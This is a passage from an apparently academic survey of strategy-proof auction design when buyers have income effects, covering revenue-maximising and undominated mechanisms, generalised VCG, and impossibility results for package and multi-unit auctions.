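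The theorem also covers only mechanisms without lotteries. Kazumura and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that deterministic auctions are simple and transparent and that sellers often prefer them. But drawing lots is a common way to treat equal claimants equally, and the theorem does not show that a seller willing to draw them must use the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism.

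## Revenue, buyer welfare and what it means to be undominated

Among the mechanisms with the five properties of the previous section (strategy-proofness, individual rationality, equal treatment of equals, no wastage and no subsidy), the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism raises the most revenue and gives every buyer the lowest welfare. Whether it is undominated therefore depends on whether we compare mechanisms by each buyer's welfare, by each buyer's welfare together with the seller's revenue, or by revenue alone. In each case, one mechanism dominates another only if it does at least as well at every preference profile.

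### The highest revenue at every profile

Kazumura and colleagues proved the revenue result in 2020 for auctions with more buyers than objects and at most one object per buyer. On any domain that is *rich*, in a sense defined below, the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism raises at least as much revenue at every profile as any other mechanism with the five properties, and no other such mechanism matches it at every profile. It therefore also has the highest expected revenue among them, however likely different preferences are, so the seller doesn't need to estimate those likelihoods. It is unusual for one mechanism to be best at every profile. A reserve price, for example, raises revenue at some profiles but loses a sale at others.

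The welfare bound of the previous section implies that, in any mechanism with the five properties, no winner pays more than the lowest market-clearing price for their object. Losers pay nothing, so revenue cannot exceed the sum of these prices, which is what the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism raises. Suppose the prices are 6 for A and 4 for B, and another such mechanism gives B to a buyer who would have preferred A at 6 to B at 4. This buyer must be at least as well off as with A at 6, so they must pay less than 4 for B. A mechanism that matches the revenue at every profile must therefore charge the lowest market-clearing prices and give each buyer an option they demand.

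Since this mechanism is efficient, a seller who cares only about revenue and accepts the five properties has no reason to sacrifice efficiency.

Without the restrictions, the seller could sometimes earn more by charging the highest market-clearing prices or by adding a participation fee. Kazumura and colleagues also give examples with quasilinear buyers for the other properties.

- **Withholding an object.** Three buyers value each of two objects at 5, 4 and 1. Both lowest market-clearing prices are 1, so revenue is 2. A second-price auction of just one of the objects would raise 4.
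- **Favouring a buyer.** The seller offers a single object to buyer 1 at a price of 7 and, if buyer 1 refuses, gives it to buyer 2 for free. If their values are 10 and 4, the seller earns 7, whereas a second-price auction would raise 4.

Strategy-proofness cannot be replaced by the weaker requirement that honesty is best on average, given what buyers believe about each other. A first-price auction can meet that requirement if buyers report their values and the mechanism calculates their equilibrium bids. With two buyers whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, each bid would be half the buyer's value. At values of 0.9 and 0.2, this auction raises 0.45, while a second-price auction raises 0.2. The first-price auction violates equal treatment when two buyers tie, but Kazumura and colleagues fix this by charging the winner of a tie their full value.

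### Which domains are rich

Richness requires the domain to include preferences of buyers who want one particular object and will pay hardly more than a given price for it. Suppose one price list has a positive price for object A and a zero price for every other object, and a second list charges more than the first for every object. For any such pair of lists, the domain must contain a preference under which the buyer's only optimal choice is A at the first list and buying nothing at the second.

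A quasilinear buyer who values A at 6.05 and B at 0.04 meets the requirement if A and B cost 6 and 0 on the first list, and 6.1 and 0.1 on the second. The replacement buyers in the proof of the welfare bound are of this kind.

Besides the quasilinear domain and the domain of all classical preferences, Kazumura and colleagues list several rich domains:

- all preferences without negative income effects;
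- all preferences of buyers who have fixed values for the objects but pay interest on whatever they borrow;
- all preferences of buyers who each have an ideal floor in a block of flats and like other floors less the further they are from it.

Any domain of classical preferences that contains a rich domain is also rich. The theorem still holds if the seller knows upper and lower limits on the buyers' values, provided the domain contains enough variety between those limits.

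The theorem based on equal treatment requires the set of possible preferences to include every classical preference, even those with enormous income effects. The revenue theorem applies even if the seller knows that borrowing is the only reason buyers' preferences are not quasilinear.

The theorem does not cover two natural domains, because they are not rich. In the first, all buyers prefer a higher floor to a lower one at the same price, so nobody would pay for the lower floor while the higher one is free. In the second, the objects are identical, so nobody would pay for one while another is free.

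In *Strategy-proof mechanism design with non-quasilinear preferences*, Sakai and Serizawa (2020) extend the revenue theorem to any number of buyers and objects. The minimum-price equilibrium mechanism is still the only one that maximises revenue at every profile, even when there are too few buyers to compete for every object.

### Subsidies with an upper limit

A seller might be willing to pay some buyers to take part, as long as its net loss never exceeds a fixed amount, whatever the buyers report. Kazumura and colleagues call this condition *no bankruptcy*. They prove that it can replace no subsidy in the revenue theorem if the domain contains every preference with a strictly positive income effect. Sakai and Serizawa show that the same replacement works for any number of buyers and objects when income effects are positive.

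The replacement does not work for quasilinear buyers. Kazumura and colleagues give an example in which subsidies let the seller earn more than a second-price auction at some profiles, but the subsidies in it have no upper limit. A small change limits them to 4. Two quasilinear buyers compete for one object:

- Buyer 1 wins if their value exceeds a hurdle, and then pays the hurdle. The hurdle is twice buyer 2's value if that value is at most 4, and buyer 2's value plus 4 otherwise.
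- If buyer 1 does not win, buyer 2 wins and pays the lowest value with which they would have won.
- Win or lose, buyer 1 also receives half of buyer 2's value, up to a maximum of 4.

At values of 10 and 4, the hurdle is 8 and the subsidy is 2, so the seller earns 6, compared with 4 in a second-price auction. If both values are 4, buyer 2 wins and pays 2, for a gain of 2, and buyer 1 receives 2. Both gain the same amount, so the mechanism treats equals equally. Neither buyer's report affects their own prices or subsidy, so neither can gain by lying.

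Large income effects prevent such schemes. In the proof of the welfare bound, two copies of the same buyer both want A at a price of 6, and only one can have it. Equal treatment requires the copy without A to gain as much as the copy that gets it. If the copies are quasilinear with a value of 6.1, a subsidy of 0.1 is enough. But a domain that contains every positive income effect includes a buyer who would initially pay at most 6.1 for A yet, after buying it for 6, would not give it up for less than a million. For any limit the seller sets, some such buyer would need a larger subsidy.

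For this buyer, saving 0.1 on A is worth as much as receiving a million without A. Ordinary borrowing costs don't produce effects nearly this large, so the result offers little reassurance to a seller who expects moderate income effects and plans to pay subsidies.

### What the five properties cost the seller

Giving up reserve prices is the main sacrifice. Myerson showed in 1981 how to maximise expected revenue from selling one object to quasilinear buyers whose values are independent draws from the same distribution. Under a standard regularity condition on the distribution, the best mechanism is a second-price auction with a reserve price. If the seller must always sell the object, his analysis leads to the second-price auction without a reserve, even when the seller may use lotteries and honesty need only be best for each buyer on average over the other buyers' values.

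With two buyers and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second-price auction has an expected revenue of 1/3. The best reserve price, 1/2, raises this to 5/12. A seller who must always sell therefore loses a fifth of the maximum expected revenue.

Nobody has a general formula for the revenue-maximising mechanism when there are several different objects. Roughgarden, Talgam-Cohen and Yan showed in 2012 that the VCG mechanism earns at least half of the highest expected revenue that any strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism can earn, if there are at least twice as many buyers as objects. This result again assumes that values are independent draws from the same regular distribution. The same researchers later showed that attracting as many extra buyers as there are objects raises expected revenue more than switching from VCG to the revenue-maximising mechanism. Both results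 assume quasilinear buyers, so they do not bound the revenue a seller loses by using VCG when buyers have income effects.

### Dominance when the seller counts and when only buyers count

If revenue counts along with the buyers' welfare, no mechanism can dominate an efficient one. A dominating mechanism would have to make someone better off at some profile without making anyone worse off, and efficiency rules this out. The minimum-price equilibrium mechanism is therefore undominated in every class that contains it. The mechanism that charges the highest market-clearing prices is also undominated, even though buyers can manipulate it, so being undominated in this sense gives no reason to choose one efficient mechanism over another.

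If only buyers' welfare counts, the welfare bound implies that every mechanism with the five properties leaves each buyer at least as well off as the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism does. Any such mechanism that makes some buyer better off at some preference profile therefore dominates it. Kazumura and colleagues proved in 2026 that no other mechanism has the five properties on the domain of all classical preferences, so the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism is undominated within the class there only because it is the only member.

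For quasilinear buyers, however, Kazumura and colleagues reproduce Tierney's mechanism, which has the five properties and works with five buyers and three objects. The first four buyers in this table have the special combination of values that triggers a discount for the fifth.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Buyer 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Buyer 3 | 0.01 | 3 | 4 |
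| Buyer 4 | 2 | 0.01 | 4 |
| Buyer 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The lowest market-clearing prices are 2 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. These are also the VCG payments, since the buyers' preferences are quasilinear. Buyer 5 gets A for 2, two of the others get B and C with no net gain, and the seller earns 9. Tierney's mechanism offers buyer 5 each object for 1 less. Buyer 5 gets A for 1, the other buyers are as well off as before, and the seller earns 8.

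Equal treatment holds here, as it does with the discounts for normal goods, because two buyers with the same values would both qualify. If buyer 5 had the same values as buyer 2, one could take A at a price of 1 and the other B at a price of 2, and each would gain 1.

Tierney's mechanism gives the same outcome as VCG when no buyer faces this combination. It is therefore never worse for any buyer and sometimes better, so it dominates ordinary VCG within the class if only buyers' welfare counts. Kazumura and colleagues note that the mechanism can be extended to several discounting combinations, and that each addition benefits some buyers at the seller's expense. They consider it difficult to describe all the mechanisms with the five properties on such domains, and it is not known which of these mechanisms are undominated for buyers.

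In practice buyers would hardly notice the difference, because the discounting combination has a probability of zero if values vary continuously and independently.

### When nobody keeps the payments

Buyers' welfare is the natural standard when there is no seller, for instance when airlines share out take-off slots. Payments then serve only to make participants report honestly, and the group wants to get back as much of the money as possible. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) studies this problem for quasilinear participants. It considers Groves mechanisms that never pay out more than they collect. Each consists of VCG plus a rebate to each participant that depends only on the others' reports.

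VCG is dominated in this class, even with a single object and three buyers. The Bailey-Cavallo mechanism gives each of n buyers a rebate of 1/n times the second-highest report among the others. If the values are 10, 9 and 6, the rebates are 2, 2 and 3, and their total of 7 is less than the VCG payment of 9.

| | Gain under VCG | Rebate | Gain with rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 (value 10) | 1 | 6/3 = 2 | 3 |
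| Buyer 2 (value 9) | 0 | 6/3 = 2 | 2 |
| Buyer 3 (value 6) | 0 | 9/3 = 3 | 3 |
| Money left over | 9 | | 2 |

Guo and colleagues prove that a mechanism in this class is undominated exactly when every rebate is as large as the ban on deficits allows. This means that for each buyer, whatever the others report, some report by that buyer would leave a surplus of zero or arbitrarily close to zero. The Bailey-Cavallo mechanism meets this condition. In the example above, if buyer 1 had reported 6, the winner would have paid 6 and the three rebates of 2 would have returned all of it, so buyer 1's rebate cannot be any larger.

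This comparison requires every participant to do at least as well. Guo and colleagues also compare the participants' total gain, and more mechanisms are dominated under that comparison. In one example with five buyers, a mechanism that is undominated for individuals returns a total of 1.5 when the values are 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2, while Bailey-Cavallo returns 2. Bailey-Cavallo never returns a smaller total than the other mechanism, but it does not dominate it individually, because a buyer gets a rebate of 0.8 under Bailey-Cavallo and 1 under the other mechanism when the others report 4, 4, 4 and 1. Comparing totals relies on quasilinearity, because income effects make money worth different amounts to different buyers.

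The rebates create envy. In the table, buyers 2 and 3 both lose, but buyer 2 gets a rebate of 2 and buyer 3 gets 3. Sprumont (2013), in *Constrained-optimal strategy-proof assignment*, studies feasible, strategy-proof, anonymous and envy-free mechanisms for one object and quasilinear buyers. The individually rational mechanisms that are undominated in this class form an infinite family with one parameter. The second-price auction is the only Groves mechanism in the family.

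No envy rules out rebates in a Groves mechanism without deficits. It requires all losers to receive the same amount. When three buyers report 10, 9 and 6, each loser receives some amount g. If buyer 2's report falls to zero, buyer 2's rebate does not change, so buyer 3 must still receive g. If buyer 3's report then also falls to zero, both still receive g. The winner's VCG payment is now zero, and individual rationality rules out an entry fee, so there is no money to pay the losers and g must be zero.

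The other mechanisms in Sprumont's family must be inefficient at some profiles, because by Holmström's theorem every efficient and strategy-proof mechanism here is a Groves mechanism. An inefficient mechanism can fund rebates to the buyers. Suppose each of two buyers can have the object at the higher of 4 and the other's report. Whether or not they win, each also receives the amount by which the other's report exceeds 4, up to a maximum of 4. This mechanism has all the properties Sprumont requires of the class.

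| Values | Gains in a second-price auction | Gains with the minimum price and rebates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 2 and 0 | 6 and 4 |
| 10 and 1 | 9 and 0 | 6 and 4 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Neither mechanism dominates the other. The second makes both buyers much better off when both values are high, but wastes the object when both are below 4. The choice between them therefore depends on how likely the different values are.

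### When no wastage rules out improvements

Alva and Manjunath (2016), in *Strategy-proof Pareto-improvement*, give conditions under which no strategy-proof mechanism can improve on another for the buyers. In their general model, each person gets at most one object on certain terms, such as a price. If a mechanism is strategy-proof, individually rational and non-wasteful, no other strategy-proof mechanism dominates it. More generally, one strategy-proof mechanism can dominate another only by assigning objects that the other leaves unassigned, not merely by rearranging the same objects.

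This result is consistent with Tierney's example, in which VCG wastes nothing and another strategy-proof mechanism dominates it, because Alva and Manjunath assume that nobody is ever indifferent between getting an object on some terms and getting nothing.

Suppose first that there are no such ties, and that a new mechanism sells A to buyer 5 for 1 where the old one charges 2. Now suppose that someone who values A at 1.5 and wants nothing else takes buyer 5's place. The new mechanism must give this replacement an object, since the replacement could otherwise gain by imitating the original buyer 5. The old mechanism gives the replacement nothing, because if it sold them an object at a price they would accept, the original buyer 5 would have gained by imitating them. The old mechanism already assigns every object, so the new one can serve the replacement only by leaving out someone whom the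 old one served. Without ties, that person was strictly better off than with nothing, so they are worse off under the new mechanism, which therefore does not dominate the old one.

In Tierney's example, the person left out had paid 2 for an object worth exactly 2 to them, so they lose nothing. Such ties are unavoidable if payments can be any amount, because every classical buyer has some price at which buying an object is just as good as getting nothing. There could be no such ties if buyers had to pay in whole pounds and nobody's willingness to pay was a whole number.

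### Whether VCG is ever the only undominated mechanism

No theorem appears to show that a generalised VCG mechanism is the only undominated strategy-proof mechanism for buyers with income effects. The known uniqueness theorems assume efficiency or fairness instead. Malik and Mishra, for example, prove that for a certain kind of package buyer with positive income effects, the generalised VCG mechanism is the only one that is efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational and gives losers no subsidy.

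The closest result concerns quasilinear buyers and Groves mechanisms that never pay anyone, which Guo and colleagues call *pay-only*. This class consists of all efficient and strategy-proof mechanisms without subsidies. A buyer who reports a value of zero for everything has a VCG payment of zero, so a positive rebate would mean paying that buyer. Since a buyer's rebate cannot depend on their own report, a pay-only mechanism can never give one and can only add charges to the VCG payments. VCG is therefore the best of these mechanisms for every buyer, and the only undominated one when only buyers' welfare counts.

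The argument fails with income effects, even for one object. Suppose the borrower would pay 8.8 for an object at the start, but only 8 after paying 4, and a quasilinear rival values it at 9. Under the generalised VCG mechanism, the rival wins and pays 8.8. If the borrower alone must pay a fixed entry fee of 4, the mechanism is still efficient and strategy-proof and pays no subsidies, but the rival pays only 8. The generalised VCG mechanism does not dominate the one with the fee, because the fee lowers what the borrower would pay for the object and so benefits the rival. To exclude the mechanism with the fee, the seller has to require individual rationality or equal treatment.

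## Buyers who only sort packages into acceptable and unacceptable

In the auctions discussed so far, each buyer could win at most one object. When buyers can win packages and their preferences are not quasilinear, a seller usually cannot combine strategy-proofness and efficiency with individual rationality and no subsidy. Malik and Mishra found an exception for buyers who regard every package as either acceptable or useless and do not mind which acceptable one they get. The generalised VCG mechanism is strategy-proof for all such buyers, and it is efficient if they have no negative income effects.

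### Dichotomous preferences

Malik and Mishra call these preferences *dichotomous*. A list of acceptable packages and one function w(t) describe the whole preference. After a payment of t, the buyer would pay up to w(t) more for any acceptable package and nothing for any other. Extra objects never make a package worse, so any package that contains an acceptable one is also acceptable. A buyer is *single-minded* if one acceptable package is contained in all the others.

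Suppose a government is selling plots of land that differ only in size, and each buyer is a firm that needs a certain area for a factory. A firm accepts any package of plots that is large enough, and it would pay nothing extra for more land. Similarly, if the links of a network are for sale, a company that wants to send data between two points accepts any package of links that contains a complete route between them.

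Malik and Mishra also mention the US incentive auction, in which the government bought licences back from television broadcasters. Milgrom and Segal, in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, analysed this purchase assuming that each station was single-minded, meaning that it could operate equally well on any of several frequencies within a suitable band and had no use for the others. The assumption is less plausible for an owner of several stations, who might gain by holding one back to get a better price for the rest.

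Buyers have dichotomous preferences in two environments from earlier sections, when there is a single object for sale and when the objects are identical and each buyer wants only one. A buyer who wants one object but would pay more for A than for B does not have a dichotomous preference.

### Why no buyer gains by lying

The generalised VCG mechanism applies the VCG formula to willingness to pay at zero payment. The other buyers' reports determine buyer i's price for each package, which equals the loss the others suffer if buyer i takes it. A buyer with a dichotomous preference wants the cheapest acceptable package if it costs less than w(0), and nothing if it costs more.

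The mechanism makes the same choice. Buyer i adds w(0) to the total willingness to pay with any acceptable package, so the total is highest with the acceptable package that leaves the others with the highest combined willingness to pay, which is also the cheapest for buyer i. Giving buyer i this package raises the total exactly when its price is below w(0). In the auction of different objects, the mechanism went wrong when it subtracted two prices from two different amounts of willingness to pay. Here it compares acceptable packages by price alone, and w(0) is by definition the correct figure for comparing the cheapest one with getting nothing. The mechanism therefore remains strategy-proof whether income effects are positive or negative.

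Each buyer needs to report only their acceptable packages and one number. Finding the assignment with the highest total can still be very hard when there are many packages, even if everyone is quasilinear. For the incentive auction, Milgrom and Segal studied clock auctions instead, in which the auctioneer lowers the prices offered to stations round by round and buys from those still in the auction at the end. In these auctions, no group of single-minded bidders can gain by lying together, as a group sometimes can in a Vickrey auction. In simulations of the US auction, one such design needed little computing time and achieved high efficiency at low prices.

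### A trade that makes the outcome inefficient

Malik and Mishra show with three buyers and two objects how efficiency can fail. Buyer 1 is quasilinear and needs both objects, while buyers 2 and 3 accept either one. At zero payment their willingness to pay is as follows:

| | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Buyer 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Buyer 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

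Selling the objects separately gives a total of 4, so the mechanism gives A to buyer 2 and B to buyer 3. Without buyer 2, the others would get a total of 3.9, with both objects going to buyer 1. With buyer 2 present, the others get 2, so buyer 2 pays the difference of 1.9. Buyer 3 pays 1.9 for the same reason, and the seller earns 3.8.

Suppose that buyers 2 and 3 have the negative income effect described earlier, so that after paying t, each would pay a further 2 + 3t for an object. Each of them then finds getting an object for 1.9 as good as getting nothing and receiving 0.025. So the seller could take the objects back, pay each of them 0.025, and sell the pair to buyer 1 for 3.9. Nobody would be worse off, and revenue would rise from 3.8 to 3.9 − 0.05 = 3.85.

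With one object, the same buyer caused no difficulty, because no loser would pay more than the winner had paid. Here the loser, buyer 1, would pay 3.9 for two objects that together sold for 3.8. The gap arises because each winner pays only 1.9, which is buyer 1's 3.9 minus the other winner's 2. Ausubel and Milgrom's example of zero revenue has the same cause. The gap depends on buyer 1 needing both objects. If buyer 1 would pay 3.9 for either object alone, every buyer would want just one object, and the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism would be efficient and strategy-proof even with negative income effects.

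The income effect in the example is strong. If willingness to pay were 2 + ct instead, each winner would accept 0.1/(1 + c) in place of the object and its price. The gap is 0.1, so the trade works only if c is more than 1, meaning that each unit a buyer has already paid raises their willingness to pay by more than one unit. Weaker effects are enough when more winners share the objects. Suppose k buyers would each pay 2 for one of k objects, and a rival would pay slightly less than 2k for all of them. The trade then works whenever c is more than 1/(k − 1). With eleven winners, this threshold is only 0.1.

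The loss can also be large. If buyer 1 in the original example valued the pair at 2.1, buyers 2 and 3 would pay 0.1 each and would accept 0.475 each to give up the objects. The trade would raise revenue from 0.2 to 2.1 − 0.95 = 1.15.

### Why positive income effects prevent the trade

With positive income effects, a winner's willingness to sell is at least its original willingness to pay. In the example, buyers 2 and 3 would then each want at least 2 for their objects, or 4 in total, but buyer 1 offers only 3.9. If the willingness to pay of buyers 2 and 3 were 2 − 0.2t, for instance, each would need a gift of 0.125 without an object to be as well off as with one at 1.9, so neither would sell for less than 2.025.

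Malik and Mishra prove that the generalised VCG mechanism is efficient for any number of buyers and objects if all preferences are dichotomous and have positive income effects (quasilinear preferences are included as the borderline case). The proof considers any other allocation that leaves no buyer worse off and bounds how much more the seller could collect. A buyer who gets an acceptable package in both allocations, or in neither, pays no more than before. A buyer who gets one only in the new allocation paid nothing before, so they add at most their willingness to pay at zero payment.

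A winner who becomes a loser must be at least as well off as before, and so receives a gift (possibly of zero). The seller loses the old price and pays the gift, and the two sum to the winner's willingness to sell. With positive income effects, which matter only for the buyers who lose their packages, this sum is at least the winner's willingness to pay at zero payment. Revenue therefore rises by at most the total willingness to pay in the new assignment minus the total in the old one. That difference cannot be positive, because the mechanism's assignment already has the highest total.

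Baisa and Burkett (2018), in *Efficient Ex Post Implementable Auctions and English Auctions for Bidders*, also assume positive wealth effects. They study an auction of one object whose value to each bidder may depend on what other bidders know. Malik and Mishra credit them with a similar intuition. Baisa and Burkett find an efficient mechanism under different conditions for sales than for purchases, which is a reason for caution in applying Malik and Mishra's theorem, which concerns a sale, to the government's purchase of broadcast licences.

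Most of the usual reasons for doubting quasilinearity, such as buyers borrowing at interest or needing to keep money for investment, point to positive income effects. Low-frequency spectrum is a possible exception.

### No mechanism for all single-minded buyers

Malik and Mishra prove that if negative income effects are possible, no mechanism without subsidies is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational, whether it is the generalised VCG mechanism or another. This holds when there are at least three buyers and two objects and the domain contains all single-minded preferences. It therefore also holds for the larger domain of all dichotomous preferences.

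The proof uses a single-minded version of the example. Buyer 1 still values the pair at 3.9, but buyer 2 now accepts only packages that contain A, and buyer 3 only packages that contain B. Buyers 2 and 3 still have a willingness to pay of 2 + 3t. Suppose that some mechanism has the four properties, and replace buyer 2 with another single-minded buyer who needs A.

- If the new buyer would pay more than 1.9 at zero payment, they must get A. Otherwise buyer 1 would have the pair, and the new buyer and buyer 3 could together buy it for more than 3.9.
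- If the new buyer is quasilinear and values A at less than 1.9, they must get nothing. Otherwise buyer 3 would have B and, because of negative income effects, would sell it for no more than 2. Buyer 1 could then buy both objects for less than 3.9.

If a mechanism charged buyer 2 more than 1.9, it would also have to charge that price to a new buyer willing to pay slightly less, which would violate individual rationality. If it charged less than 1.9, a new buyer who valued A at slightly more than the price would get nothing and would gain by imitating buyer 2. So buyer 2 must pay exactly 1.9, and buyer 3 must too, by the same argument. But at those prices the trade described above would improve the outcome.

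The theorem depends on both the number of objects and the number of buyers. With one object, the mechanism is efficient whatever the income effects. It is also efficient with two buyers and any number of objects. If both buyers can get acceptable packages at once, they get them for free. Otherwise only one buyer can win, so the auction works like one for a single object.

A seller who faces negative income effects can keep the generalised VCG mechanism, which loses some efficiency but keeps the other three properties. Shinozaki (2023), in *Non-obvious manipulability and efficiency in package assignment problems with money*, instead keeps efficiency and weakens strategy-proofness to non-obvious manipulability, which rules out only lies that improve a buyer's best or worst possible result. The paper starts from an auction in which winners pay what they reported. In the example, buyers 2 and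 3 would pay 2 each, for a total of 4, which is more than buyer 1's offer of 3.9.

Shinozaki removes the obvious reason to underreport by giving all the objects for free to any buyer whose reported willingness to pay is far enough above everyone else's, a device like the one Kurashita and Sakai use for identical objects. The modified auction works for packages in general, whether income effects are positive or negative, but it is as fragile as theirs when buyers expect serious competition.

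### Why no other mechanism works under positive income effects

Malik and Mishra study domains of dichotomous preferences with positive income effects, where each domain includes all quasilinear dichotomous preferences. They prove that the generalised VCG mechanism is the only mechanism on these domains that is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational and gives no subsidy.

As with a single object, efficiency alone allows assignments other than the one the generalised VCG mechanism chooses. Suppose that the borrower from earlier sections, whose willingness to pay is 8.8 at zero payment, needs both A and B, while one quasilinear rival values A at 5 and another values B at 4. The mechanism sells to the rivals because their combined value of 9 exceeds 8.8, but selling the pair to the borrower at 5 would also be efficient.

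The proof rules out that sale as before, by replacing the buyer with a quasilinear one who values the pair at 6. This new buyer would also get the pair for 5, and the two rivals could then buy it from the new buyer.

When there are many buyers, Malik and Mishra repeat this step. Suppose a mechanism chooses an assignment whose total willingness to pay is below the maximum. They look for a buyer who gains from this mechanism but would gain nothing from the generalised VCG mechanism. They replace this buyer with a quasilinear one who wants only the package the original buyer won, and whose value for it lies between the price and the original buyer's willingness to pay. The new buyer gets the same package at the same price but values it less, so the total for any assignment that gives them this package falls. The maximum does not fall, because the other buyers could already reach it on their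 own, as the original buyer would have gained nothing under the generalised VCG mechanism. The chosen assignment therefore remains short of the maximum.

Eventually no such buyer is left to replace. Every winner who would have to give up a package to reach the best assignment is then either quasilinear or paying their full willingness to pay. In both cases they would sell for exactly their willingness to pay, however large the original buyers' income effects were. The seller could therefore move the objects to the best assignment and keep the difference as extra revenue. This contradicts efficiency, so the mechanism must always choose an assignment with the highest total willingness to pay. The payments follow as in the single-object case, since any other price would let some buyer gain by lying or leave some winner worse off than with nothing.

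By the theorem, the seller cannot avoid low revenue by switching to another mechanism with the four properties. The preferences in Ausubel and Milgrom's example are all dichotomous and quasilinear, so every such mechanism must give the two licences away for free.

These theorems do not cover buyers with a fixed budget. *Pareto optimal budgeted combinatorial auctions* (Le, 2018) proposes a truncated VCG mechanism for such buyers. According to Malik and Mishra, this mechanism has the four properties at almost all profiles if buyers are single-minded and have no income effects apart from the budget. Le also proves that, for a single good, any efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism must agree with the truncated VCG mechanism almost everywhere.

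### One other preference brings the impossibility back

The positive result depends on every buyer being indifferent among acceptable packages. Malik and Mishra take any domain that contains all quasilinear dichotomous preferences and add a single preference with three properties:

- At zero payment, the buyer would pay different amounts for some two objects.
- At zero payment, the buyer would pay less for any two objects together than the sum of what they would pay for each alone.
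- If one object at a higher price is as good as another at a lower price, the buyer prefers the dearer one when both prices fall by the same amount. This is a strict form of the positive income effect.

No mechanism then has the four properties if there are at least four buyers and at least two objects. With exactly two objects, this impossibility already holds with three buyers. The added preference can belong to a buyer who wants only one object but would pay more for B than for A.

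To see why, suppose that buyer 1 is quasilinear, needs both A and B, and values the pair at 5. Buyers 2 and 3 can each use only one object. They each have 2 in cash and can borrow more at 25% interest. Either would get a benefit of 3.25 from A or 4.5 from B, so starting from zero payment, either would pay at most 3 for A or 4 for B. These are the amounts in Malik and Mishra's example.

The generalised VCG mechanism gives one object to each of buyers 2 and 3. Suppose buyer 2 gets A and pays 5 − 4 = 1, while buyer 3 gets B and pays 5 − 3 = 2. Buyer 2 gains 2.25, but would gain 2.5 from getting B at a price of 2. Buyer 2 can get B at that price by claiming to be single-minded, with a value of 4 for B and no interest in A. The mechanism then gives A to buyer 3.

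The borrowers satisfy the third property only at some prices, but the proof needs it for just one comparison. Here that comparison is the fall from prices of 3 and 4 to prices of 1 and 2, and the property holds there.

The minimum-price equilibrium mechanism solved a similar problem when every buyer wanted one object. It cannot do so here, because any mechanism with the four properties must charge 1 for A and 2 for B. If a quasilinear buyer who wants only A replaces buyer 2 and values A at more than 1, efficiency requires that the new buyer get A, because the new buyer and buyer 3 would together pay more than the 5 that buyer 1 would pay.

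If the new buyer values A at less than 1, they must get nothing. If they got A and buyer 3 got B, buyer 3 would have to pay the full 4. Otherwise a quasilinear buyer who wants only B and values it at 4 would gain by imitating buyer 3, since the uniqueness theorem implies that this buyer would win nothing by reporting honestly. But if buyer 3 pays 4, buyer 1 can buy out both winners for less than 5, so the outcome is inefficient. The price of A for buyer 2 is therefore exactly 1. The same argument gives a price of 2 for B when buyer 2 claims to want only B, and buyer 2 gains by making this claim.

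Market-clearing prices would have to add up to at least 5, because buyer 1 would otherwise want the pair. Buyers 2 and 3 could then do better by claiming to want only one of the objects, and to value A at little more than 1 or B at little more than 2.

With more than two objects, the proof uses a fourth buyer who would pay a very large amount for all the objects except A and B, which leaves only A and B for the first three buyers. Malik and Mishra do not know whether the impossibility holds with more than two objects and only two or three buyers, but they conjecture that it does not.

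The theorem also shows that the seller needs to know what kind of buyers will take part. The generalised VCG mechanism works if all buyers have dichotomous preferences with positive income effects, and the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism works if all buyers want only one object. If each buyer could be of either kind, no mechanism has the four properties. In the land sale, this could happen if some firms need several adjoining plots while others need only one and would pay more for a plot near a road. The theorem does not limit how much a buyer can gain by lying. In the example with borrowing at 25% interest, buyer 2 gains 0.25, about a tenth of the gain from an honest report.

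## Several identical units per buyer

When buyers can win several identical units, the price of the first unit affects how much a buyer would pay for the second. The generalised VCG mechanism still works if each further unit is worth at least as much to a buyer as the one before. If later units are worth less, as economists usually assume, adding a single preference with income effects to a domain of quasilinear ones can rule out every mechanism that is efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational and gives losers no subsidy.

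### How the price of the first unit changes the value of the second

Suppose two buyers compete for two identical units. Buyer 1 would pay up to 4 for one unit. After paying t for it, where t is between 0 and 4, buyer 1 would pay up to 3 − t/2 for the other. Shinozaki and colleagues use this preference in their 2025 paper.

| Price paid for the first unit | Willingness to pay for the second |
|---|---|
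| 0 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |

The income effect is positive and strong. A buyer's willingness to pay falls by 0.5 for each 1 already paid, as it would if the buyer borrowed at 100% interest.

The generalised VCG mechanism uses only the bottom row. Starting with no units, buyer 1 would pay up to 4 for one unit and up to 5 for both, so the mechanism values the second unit at 1. That is correct if buyer 1 has paid 4 for the first unit, but winners usually pay less than they are willing to.

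Let buyer 2 be quasilinear, with a value of 1.5 for one unit and 1.2 for a second. The total value is 5.5 if each buyer gets one unit, 5 if buyer 1 gets both and 2.7 if buyer 2 does, so each gets one. Buyer 1 pays 2.7 − 1.5 = 1.2, and buyer 2 pays 5 − 4 = 1. But after paying only 1.2, buyer 1 would pay 2.4 for the other unit, and buyer 2 would sell it for 1.5, so the outcome is inefficient.

Buyer 1 can also gain by lying. Under the VCG formula, buyer 1 would pay 2.7 for both units, 1.5 more than for one. If buyer 1 reports a willingness to pay of 6 for the pair instead of 5, buyer 1 wins both and so gets a second unit worth 2.4 for an extra 1.5.

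Market-clearing prices solved a similar problem for buyers who want one object each, but they do not solve it for buyers who want several units. A buyer who wants two units can lower the price of the first by understating demand for the second. Baisa (2019), in *Efficient Multi-unit Auctions for Normal Goods*, points out that uniform-price auctions, where every unit sells at the same price, create this incentive. The incentive does not depend on income effects.

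### When later units are worth at least as much as earlier ones

The general results use a buyer's *incremental valuations*. For any starting outcome and any number of units, there is a payment that would leave the buyer just as well off as in that outcome. The incremental valuation of a unit is the rise in this payment when the buyer gets that unit too. If buyer 1 starts with no units and pays nothing, the incremental valuations are 4 and 1. For a quasilinear buyer, they are the values of successive units, whatever the starting outcome.

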